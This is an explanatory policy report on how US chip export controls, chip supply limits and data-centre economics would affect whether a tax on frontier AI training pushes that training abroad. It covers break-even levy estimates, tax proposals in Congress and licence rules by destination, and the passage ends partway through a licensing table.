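# How chip export controls and supply shortages limit where taxed AI training could move

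## What does it mean for taxed AI training to move abroad?

Frontier training is the training of an AI model at or near the largest scale in use at the time. A handful of companies, most of them American, do it in very large data centres full of specialised chips. If one country taxed this training because of the risks powerful models create, a developer there could pay the tax, train less, or train in a country where the tax does not apply. Economists call it leakage when activity escapes a tax by moving elsewhere. The best-known example comes from climate policy, where a carbon price in one country may push some steel or cement production into another.

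The best AI chips are harder to buy in many countries than a steel furnace, because the United States decides, on national-security grounds, which countries may receive them, and because factories make fewer than customers want. There is no direct evidence on whether these two limits would keep taxed training at home, or at least steer it towards a short list of countries, since no country seems to have tried such a tax. The available evidence comes from export rules, trade data, models of data-centre costs and estimates of smuggling. A tax in the United States is the natural case to study, because most of the world's AI computing power is there.

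### What a training run needs

To train AI abroad, a developer needs chips, electricity, a site that can house and power the chips, and people who know how to run them. Frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, so 100,000 of them cost about $3.4 billion, not including the building. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 need about 100 megawatts, plus power for cooling and networking. Epoch AI estimates that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies whose accounts allow a breakdown.

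Staff are the easiest of these to deal with. Engineers start and supervise a training run over a network, and most never need to see the machines, so a developer can train in another country while its researchers stay in San Francisco.

The chips themselves come out of a short and narrow supply chain:

- Designers draw up the chips: Nvidia accounts for about half of all units sold and over 66% of computing capacity, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest.
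- One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.
- Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough for AI work.
- TSMC then joins processor and memory in one unit, a step called advanced packaging, for which its main process is CoWoS.

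Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards, build the boards into servers and fit the servers into racks. Huawei is partly outside this supply chain because it lost access to TSMC under US export controls. It now relies on a separate manufacturing chain, which supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

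A country that wants to host somebody else's training run needs deliveries from this chain, though it doesn't need to own any part of it. The governments and firms along the chain therefore have a say in where training can go.

### The tax

An AI-risk tax is meant to make developers pay for the expected harm of training or running powerful models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $100 million, and a tax of that size would make the developer weigh the damage as if it were its own. The hard part is defending an estimate of the probability, and there is no settled way to make one.

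No government appears to levy an AI-risk tax as of December 2026. Epoch AI notes that several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a stated amount of computing, and these are the closest rules in force. They raise no revenue, but they offer a possible tax base, since officials who can count the arithmetic operations in a training run can also tax them.

Moving training abroad helps a developer avoid a tax only if the tax depends on where training happens. An American company that trained in Norway would still owe a tax that covered American companies' training worldwide or models sold to American customers. The rest of this report assumes a tax based on where training happens, which is the version most exposed to leakage.

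### Leakage and the leakage rate

Leakage is taxed activity that reappears in places the tax does not reach. The leakage rate puts a number on it:

leakage rate = rise in untaxed training abroad ÷ fall in taxed training at home

If the tax reduces training at home by 100 units and 30 units reappear abroad, the rate is 30%, and the world does 70 units less training than it would have done without the tax. At a rate of 100%, the tax moves training abroad without reducing the total. The rate can exceed 100%, for instance if developers who move find cheaper electricity and use the savings to train more than before.

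The rise in training abroad and the fall at home are both measured against what would have happened without the tax. In a slow-moving industry, one can often compare the year before with the year after and get a tolerable error, but AI computing grows far too fast for that. Suppose the home country does 100 units of training now and would do 260 next year without a tax, while other countries do 40 now and would do 104. With the tax, the home country does 220 next year and other countries do 116. The tax has therefore reduced home training by 40 units and raised training abroad by 12, which is again a leakage rate of 30%. Comparing home training before and after the tax would not reveal this, because it more than doubled. Measuring leakage after a real tax would require estimating how much training would have happened at home and abroad without it, and the answer would depend heavily on those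 estimates.

The rate also measures computing rather than harm. If the country that receives the 30 units has weaker safety rules than the country that lost them, the tax has prevented less than 70% of the harm it targeted. If its rules are stricter, the tax has prevented more than 70%. Training that moves to a country with an equivalent tax is not leakage in this sense, because it is still taxed.

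### Where the chips are now

Because chips differ so much in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that some 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction in July 2026, amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI computing. This implies that the world total had grown to somewhere above 40 million.

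The best current data on where this capacity went are the chip-import figures that Epoch released on October 27, 2026 and updated on November 12. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries combined have received about 18%. The American share has been rising and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share by number of chips is higher than its share of computing power, at 18%, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

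Splitting the remaining 18% requires older data of a different kind, lists of known clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one machine). In May 2025 Epoch AI put about three-quarters of cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, and described Germany, Japan and France as marginal. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) gives a July 2025 tally of Epoch AI's cluster data, with about 4% in the European Union and just under 10% in all remaining countries.

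| Estimate | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by destination, 2022 to 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Known clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Known clusters, July 2025 (from Federal Reserve totals) | 69% | 18% | EU 4%, rest 10% |

The American share is around 70% or 75%, however it is counted. The other figures in the table are less certain because the cluster lists cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity. The Chinese figures are a lower bound, since few Chinese operators publish their capacity. One or two large sites missing from the lists could noticeably change the European figure.

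Customs records cover much more. They work for AI chips because nearly all advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan and cross a border on the way to their users, and each crossing leaves a record. Epoch adds data on domestic production, which includes chips that never leave the country where they were made.

Estimating national shares from those records takes a fair amount of judgement, though. Customs officers record goods by category and value, and no category contains only AI chips. The Federal Reserve economists used three codes from the international list of traded goods that cover servers, graphics processors and parts. These codes also include ordinary computers and miss some AI equipment filed elsewhere. Two countries may also classify the same shipment differently. In July 2025, under one of the three codes, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan, while Taiwan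 recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the United States. Across all three codes, the totals were $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion, so the two countries' records for that month differed much more in how they classified the goods than in total value.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as a possible sign of smuggling.

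Chips can also pass through other countries before they reach the one that uses them. A processor may leave Taiwan for Mexico, go into a server there and enter the United States as part of a computer. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) calculates that Taiwan and Mexico together account for about half of all US trade in these products, so counting chips only by the first country they enter would credit Mexico with a large share that it merely assembles into servers. Figures for semiconductors in general show how far off raw trade data can be. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States must import about 15% of global chip production on net to cover its use. Official statistics, which count a chip inside a finished product as that product, show it importing $40 billion of chips in 2023,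 or 3% of world chip imports.

### The place, the owner and the user

The import data show which countries chips are in, but not who owns them or who trains on them. For AI chips, these three questions often have different answers. For example, Epoch AI recorded in 2025 that Oracle was to lease a planned cluster in Abilene, Texas, and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All the parties to that arrangement were American, but for a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is the builder, American companies are partners in running it, and OpenAI is the intended user of one large part.

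Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, get almost all their computing from cloud companies. Most of the world's AI chips belong to five American hyperscalers (companies that own very large data centres), four of which rent out part of their capacity. Epoch therefore keeps one count of chips owned and a separate count of the computing that developers use, which is set out in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

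Ownership figures and import data measure different things, and mixing them up leads to mistakes. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI computing at the end of 2025, about half of China's share in the import data. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent offshore, and it covers a different period, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper on the cluster data, makes the general point that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach it through the cloud.

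Governments face the same difficulty. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes a country's headquarter territory, meaning activity linked to firms based there, from its production territory, meaning activity on its soil, possibly under foreign ownership. Switzerland has nine positions in the AI supply chain by headquarters and one by production, while Vietnam has one and four. Liu and Turobov think neither kind of link amounts to government control. A host government may not even have a full list of the companies involved. On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said his country had asked the United States which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

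A tax based on where training happens applies to any company that trains AI in the taxing country, regardless of the nationality of the company or the data center's owner. If OpenAI stopped renting chips in Texas and rented chips in Abu Dhabi instead, the tax base would shrink, even though the user was still the same American company and no chips had changed owners.

### Four routes out

Training can escape a tax by at least four routes, and export controls and shortages bear on each of them differently.

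The quickest way to move training abroad is to shift a run to foreign capacity that the developer already owns or can rent. Only data crosses the border, so a shortage of new chips is no obstacle in itself, but the developer is limited to capacity that already exists. If the 18% outside the United States and China applies to a world total of somewhat over 40 million H100-equivalents, the rest of the world has 7 or 8 million, many times what one frontier run uses. But this capacity is spread across many sites and countries, and other customers are already using most of it. A developer needs a very large block in one place, or in a few well-connected places, and has to outbid the current customers for it.

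A company can also leave its existing machines where they are and send its next chip deliveries abroad. This could shift computing faster than it would shift capacity in most industries, because the stock of AI chips is so new. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* calculates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even at 2.6-fold, about 62% of the capacity in place a year from now has yet to be installed. A developer whose own fleet grew at that rate, and which sent every new chip abroad, would have most of its computing outside the taxing country within a year. It would need export permission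 where the rules require it, and a site with enough power for the chips. Clusters announced for 2030 would give countries outside the United States, the European Union and China about four-fifths as much computing as the United States, according to the Federal Reserve totals, which also count undated projects as if they would be ready by then.

The most literal way to move training abroad is to ship installed servers. The owner must shut down and ship the machines, obtain any licence required for the destination, and rebuild the cluster, earning nothing from the servers in the meantime. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A server shipped two years after its chips were released therefore has perhaps two years of frontier training left, minus the months in transit.

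Leakage can also happen without any developer moving. A taxed developer trains less or charges more, and a rival in an untaxed country grows as a result. Some of this growth comes from customers switching to the cheaper model, and some comes through the chip market. If a taxed company cancels an order for 10,000 chips while other buyers are waiting, the seller will offer them to the next in line. The chips add to leakage if that buyer uses them to train frontier models in an untaxed country, just as if the first company had shipped them there, but not if it uses them to run a chatbot service in Ohio. This kind of growth would be hard to detect in trade data, which doesn't distinguish chips an untaxed rival buys because of the tax from chips it would have bought anyway.

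## How high would a tax have to be to make moving worthwhile?

A developer gains by moving training abroad only if the tax it saves exceeds the cost of moving. With all future sums discounted to their value today, the condition is:

tax saved > cost of delay + extra power costs + extra insurance + lost local incentives + other moving costs

The tax saved is the home tax minus any similar tax in the host country. Some terms on the right can be negative, because a site abroad may have cheaper electricity or a faster grid connection. The size of these terms also depends on how the developer moves. A company that builds abroad may wait a long time for its data centre. One that rents machines already running there hardly waits, and its main concern is the rent.

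### The costs of building elsewhere

Estimates for most of these terms come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The report models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. In the model, a hyperscaler builds the site from scratch, pays for it out of its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are a generation newer than the H100. The model averages two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on gas turbines until the connection arrives.

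A site's life-cycle value is its income minus its costs over twelve years, with new chips every four, plus a terminal value for what the site is worth at the end. The terminal value is eight times the site's average yearly operating earnings, and all amounts are discounted at 6% a year after inflation. Income comes from renting out the chips at $10 an hour, 70% of the time, with the price falling as newer chips appear. If a company uses the chips itself, its income is counted as the rent it could have charged. An American site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and its life-cycle value is about $10 billion.

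A one-year delay reduces that value by $543 million, doubling the electricity price by $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives by $338 million. Moderate server tariffs reduce it by $172 million, assuming a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it. Wages and land prices make little difference because computing equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of the capital cost and costs about the same everywhere.

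### The break-even levy

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value. Value rises faster than revenue because most costs stay the same. If the relation is linear, each 1% of revenue is worth 1.7% of value, or about $170 million. A levy on revenue has the same effect on the owner as an equal loss of revenue, provided the owner bears all of it. The levy that costs as much as a year's delay is therefore:

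$543 million ÷ $170 million per 1% of revenue = 3.2% of revenue

That is about $75 million in the first full year. The same division converts the model's other losses into levies.

| Change to an American site | Loss of life-cycle value | Levy that costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million | 5.2% of revenue |
| One-year delay | $543 million | 3.2% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 2.6% |
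| Six-month delay | $353 million | 2.1% |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | 2.0% |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million | 1.3% |
| Moderate server tariffs | $172 million | 1.0% |

A developer can add up the rows to estimate the cost of a particular move. Moving to a country where building takes a year longer, electricity costs 50% more and the government offers no incentives would cost about $1.1 billion, so a levy would have to exceed 6.5% of revenue to justify the move. A host country can make moving cheaper by offering incentives, and a home state can do so by withdrawing its own. Virginia's lawmakers kept their sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment in 2026 but added a tax on the electricity data centres use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

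The table omits insurance, which matters mainly in the Gulf. After war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues added war insurance to the model, at 0.5% of capital spending a year for a short conflict and 1% for a long one. They put the land for such a site at $61 million, about 1% of capital spending, so the total would be very roughly $6 billion. War insurance would then cost $30 million to $60 million a year, or 1.3% to 2.5% of first-year revenue. They also cite a much higher estimate of $5 million for every $100 million of cover. Insuring the whole site at that price would cost $300 million a year, more than a 12% levy would take in the first year.

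The calculation also gives a rough estimate of the AI-risk tax that would make moving worthwhile. A 100-megawatt site is now too small for frontier training, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that most costs grow in proportion to size, so the percentages should hold for a 1-gigawatt site. Such a site would earn nearly $24 billion in its first full year, and a year's delay would cost 3.2% of that, or about $770 million. If the site does one frontier run a year, the $100 million tax in the earlier example, which assumed a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, is far too small to justify the delay. At one in 1,000, the tax is $1 billion, which is more than the delay would cost. The two are equal at about one in 1,300.

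### How far to trust the 3%

The linear relation is a fairly safe assumption for a small levy. If 1% of revenue is worth $170 million, the site's discounted revenue is about $17 billion and its discounted costs are about $7 billion. A levy of a few per cent leaves the site very profitable, so the owner has little reason to run it differently. With a levy of 30%, owners might run their sites differently, for instance by keeping old chips for longer.

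The cost of delay is much less certain. Pushing every payment and receipt back by a year at a 6% discount rate lowers their value by 5.7%, close to the 5.4% loss in the model, so the model in effect assumes that a late data centre earns roughly the same money a year later. A frontier developer may lose far more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that getting computing power earlier leads to better models, which bring in customers and help to build the next generation. A developer that fell a year behind its rivals might never catch up, and would accept a much higher tax to avoid the delay.

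The threshold also depends on the discount rate. A smaller company whose investors want 12% a year would lose 10.7% of the site's value in a year's delay, and would not move until the levy passed about 6%, assuming a given levy still took the same share of value. The model's delay figures are also uneven because it discounts in whole years. A three-month delay costs $178 million, and four times that is $712 million, equivalent to a levy of 4.2%, so even within the model the threshold of "about 3%" could just as well be 4%.

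The tax costs the owner less if it can charge customers more. If an owner passed on half of the tax, the rate would have to exceed 6.4% before a year's delay became the better choice. But customers who can rent untaxed chips abroad will not pay much more at home, so the easier it is to move, the less of the tax owners can pass on.

Profitability may matter more than any of this. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (2026), by Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the example of a much less profitable data centre, with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin before tax. A 3% levy would cost it $6.6 million, or a fifth of its profit. At that margin, each 1% levied on revenue takes nearly 7% of profit, and a levy of only 0.8% would cost as much as a year's delay. Sites full of new AI chips currently earn far more than this. However, Phillips-Robins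 and colleagues consider their revenue figures much less certain than their cost figures, and a fall in the price of computing would lower the break-even levy.

The 3% break-even also assumes that the levy is permanent, so that it reduces terminal value as well as annual earnings, and that companies can deduct it from their taxable profits. A developer that expected the next government to repeal the levy would save less by leaving. If companies could not deduct it, the break-even would be lower, though no lower than about 2.5% with a corporate tax rate of 21%.

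Companies' behaviour suggests that the model omits something large. In the model, even without a tax, and ignoring war, a site in the United Arab Emirates is worth 3.5% more than an American one, yet the American share of new computing power has been rising. Either the Emirates have too few suitable sites, or export licences, security worries and other obstacles cost companies at least 3.5% of a site's value, equivalent to a tax of about 2% of revenue.

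### If only training is taxed, or the capacity already exists

The levy considered so far applies to everything the chips do, but an AI-risk tax on training would exclude inference, the work of answering users' questions. Suppose training brings in a quarter of a site's revenue. An owner who built the whole site abroad would bear the full cost of a year's delay to save tax on only that quarter, so the tax would have to reach about 13% of training revenue before moving saved money.

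However, the owner can build only its training capacity abroad and keep inference at home. The delay then affects only the part that would have been taxed, and the break-even tax falls back to about 3% of training revenue. A company that already has data centres in both places can move inference home and training abroad without building anything, as long as one of its foreign sites is large enough for the training run. This causes almost no delay, so a much smaller tax could make moving worthwhile.

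A developer that rents chips can decide where to train by comparing prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged in January 2026 for chips of the H100's generation. Prices in most of the model's countries were within 10% of one another, with South Korea 23% higher. If chips abroad cost 5% more than at home, a 6% tax on domestic rent would make the foreign ones cheaper, and if prices were equal, almost any tax would. However, these were prices for inference, and a developer that wanted tens of thousands of connected chips at once would probably have to pay much more.

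A tax of 1% or 2% could therefore move rented training abroad while barely affecting decisions about new construction. How much training moved would depend on how many large blocks of foreign chips were available to rent.

### An industry estimate of lost construction

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) seems to answer this question directly. The US government put a 25% tariff on advanced chips in January 2026 but exempted those for American data centres. The paper estimates what would happen if the tariff applied to data centres too, covering servers as well as chips. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), is a trade body that wants to keep the exemption.

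CCIA reckons that 78% of data-centre spending goes on computing equipment and that the United States imports about 80% of that equipment. If buyers bear the whole tariff, it amounts to a tax on construction of 78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%. CCIA estimates that this would relocate, cancel or delay about 20% of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030, worth some $450 billion. The 20% is a weighted average over three kinds of builder:

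| Builder | Share of planned construction | Assumed share affected | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers spending their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers and AI cloud companies that borrow | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2 points |

The shares in the third column are assumptions. CCIA says borrowers should be hit hardest because their investors typically expect returns of 11% to 19%, and a 15.6% cost increase would use up most of the margin. That is a good reason to assume a higher share for borrowers than for hyperscalers, but it doesn't explain the choice of 40%. If their share were 20%, the total would fall from 20% to 14%.

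More importantly for leakage, CCIA doesn't separate construction that would move abroad from construction that would start late or not at all. Borrowers account for more than half of the total, and their 40% combines all three outcomes. CCIA names foreign alternatives (Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf) only for the smallest group, which accounts for 2 of the 20 points. The 20% is consistent with a leakage rate (the share of lost American construction that reappears elsewhere) of 10% if only those 2 points moved abroad, or 100% if all 20 did.

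The Carnegie model does little to narrow this down. Scaling its tariff result up to a 25% rate that buyers bear in full gives a loss of about $360 million, well below the cost of a year's delay. Applying CCIA's 15.6% to roughly $6 billion of capital spending gives more than $900 million, well above that cost. Part of the gap arises because the Carnegie tariff covers only servers assembled in Taiwan, while CCIA's covers imported computing equipment in general.

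### The dispute over compute taxes

Much of the argument about taxing AI computing has little to do with where training happens. In a working paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish a tax on the stock of hardware from a tax on its use. A yearly charge on each chip taxes the stock, so it works as a tax on capital and discourages companies from buying chips. A charge on the text or images that AI produces taxes use, and it works like a sales tax if only final consumers pay it.

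Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing use as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces, and they would exempt businesses and AI development. They rely on a result published in 1971 by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume and avoid taxing the inputs to production, because taxing inputs makes the whole economy less efficient. In a version for general readers, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council. Anthropic had no say in the analysis.) They would reconsider if AI systems ever used most of the economy's output, since taxes on consumption would then miss much of it.

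Frontier training uses hardware, but nobody consumes a training run, so by this reasoning a government that only wants revenue should not tax it. An AI-risk tax is instead meant to correct for harm. Korinek and Lockwood accept a similar argument about a different harm, saying that taxes on robots or computing could steer companies towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them.

A company can escape a tax on the stock of chips by keeping its chips abroad, but not a tax on American consumers' AI spending.

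Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that compute taxes raise the cost of everything made with AI, from drug discovery to weather forecasts, and discourage investment. He expects them to raise little money, because spending on computing is small compared with the economy. He also argues that a tax in the United States alone would push training runs to Canada, the Gulf or wherever power is cheap and taxes are low. He doubts that the harms outweigh the benefits to others, since companies learn from one another's AI work, which could even justify a subsidy. For the opposing view, he quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

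Albrecht also thinks legislators could not define the tax base, and asks whether a chip that renders a video game would count. This is a serious problem for a general compute tax but a smaller one for a tax on frontier training, because frontier runs are few and very large. A developer might still split a run or relabel part of it to stay under a threshold.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax would only send investment elsewhere, without slowing AI worldwide. It names Brazil, Mexico and the Emirates as places already attracting data centres. This amounts to a leakage rate of about 100%, but ITIF gives no estimate to support it. On the Carnegie figures, a 1% levy would rarely justify building abroad, and part of any reduction in training would come from developers training less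 rather than moving. ITIF also objects that a tax would slow productivity growth, do little to protect government revenue, and address a wave of unemployment that ITIF considers very unlikely. The last two objections apply to taxes meant to replace lost wages or revenue, and have little bearing on a tax on catastrophic risk.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026, mostly to raise money for workers and communities. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that people are debating "which tax?" before settling what the tax is for. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that the AI boom contributes little to public funds and lists possible taxes, on targets ranging from chips to robotaxis.

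Some proposals are too small to affect where companies locate. Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop companies deducting the full cost of AI data-centre equipment in the year they buy it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, largely by collecting the same tax sooner. Losing the immediate deduction would cost the Carnegie site $61 million, equivalent to a levy of 0.4% of revenue. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed taxing data centres' electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The Carnegie model assumes that an American site pays 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the tax would raise its power costs by about 13%, equivalent to a levy of less than 0.4% of revenue.

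Two other bills are harder to convert. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process, at a rate tied to unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

Senator Ron Wyden's plan comes closest to the break-even. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a tax on the gross receipts of American data centres at a "low single-digit rate". Companies that use their own data centres have no receipts to tax, so the staff would calculate a minimum figure for them from the site's costs plus a profit margin. An AI-risk tax would need a similar rule, since a developer that trains on its own chips doesn't bill anyone for the computing. Wyden released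 draft legislation in October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

At 3%, this tax would cost the Carnegie site almost as much as a year's delay. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supports the plan, and the committee staff argue that companies are spending so heavily on data centres that the tax would not stop construction. Lautz and colleagues reply that the proposal doesn't cover data centres abroad and so could push investment there. They also calculate that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% or even 200% of a company's profit, depending on its expenses.

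The staff paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. It suggests the answer should depend partly on how far "non-tax barriers will independently prevent this avoidance". It doesn't name the barriers, but export controls on AI chips are an obvious candidate.

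## Which countries may lawfully receive advanced AI chips?

Export controls can reduce leakage only if they stop the companies that owe the tax from using chips abroad. As of December 2026, US rules mostly don't stop them. The rules require an export licence (government permission to send a controlled item to a given destination or user) for advanced chips bound for China and other countries that the US government considers security risks, most of the Gulf, and a few countries where officials worry about smuggling. Shipments to America's main allies need no licence. The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The rule extended the licence requirement to five more countries but exempted American companies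 operating there, provided the seller reports the shipment.

### How a US rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US law governs the sale of an Nvidia chip made at TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, and a performance threshold determines which chips count as advanced.

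BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created the two categories of controlled chip now in use, 3A090.a for the most powerful and 3A090.b for a weaker group. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates it by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

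990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. The higher category starts at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon, so a designer can't avoid the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The chips companies buy for frontier training today are well above these thresholds. Servers containing controlled chips are also controlled, under category 4A090.

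Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that companies design and make entirely abroad using US technology. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide from an international law firm, explains that there are more than a dozen such rules, for particular countries, companies or products. The rule for advanced chips covers practically everything Nvidia and its competitors order from TSMC, because TSMC uses American manufacturing equipment and the chip designers use American software.

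The November rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip above the threshold is therefore subject to US law wherever it goes, but the seller needs a licence only for certain destinations and recipients. A shipment from Taiwan to Norway, for example, needs none. To change that, US officials would only have to add Norway to the list of destinations, since they already claim jurisdiction over the chip.

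The controls cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A Malaysian company may therefore need a US licence to sell its chips to another company in Malaysia.

TSMC can't always tell what a customer's chip is for. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced processors belong to the higher category unless they can show otherwise. BIS (2026) lists three ways to rebut this presumption, which depend on whether the government has approved or authorised the chip's designer or packager. The November rule closed some of these routes to designers based in places where AI chip imports require a US export licence. A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips will therefore find it hard to design its own and have TSMC make them.

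### The destination and the parent company

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and one country can be in several. Three of the D groups matter for AI chips: D:1 for national-security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other partners that qualify for easier treatment. The regulation on chip exports, in the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), combined these groups in June 2026 into a test for the weaker category of chips:

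licence needed = country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, and not in A:5 or A:6

Israel, for example, has long been in both D:4 and A:6, so the test exempts it. The June text still required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country. That requirement was left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The November rule repealed it and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored the earlier licence requirements for the three D groups.

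As well as the destination, BIS considers where the recipient and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) are headquartered. If either is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, the seller needs a licence wherever the chips are going. Without this rule, a company in Beijing could avoid the restrictions by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Oslo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

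The headquarters test dates from November 2023, but the government's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the test still applied. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that the test still applies and that it also covers subsidiaries that companies headquartered in embargoed countries have elsewhere.

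The two tests often give different results, and a recipient that fails either one needs a licence. A Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary passes the destination test but fails the headquarters test, while an American company's office in Shanghai passes the headquarters test but fails the destination test, so both need licences.

The November rule also requires a licence for new chips going to a data centre in any country if the seller knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

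### The map in December 2026

The table shows who needs a licence for the most powerful chips. All rows except the last cover cases where the recipient has no parent company in an embargoed country and the data centre doesn't supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

| Destination | Local developer | US-headquartered developer |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No licence | No licence |
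| India | No licence | No licence |
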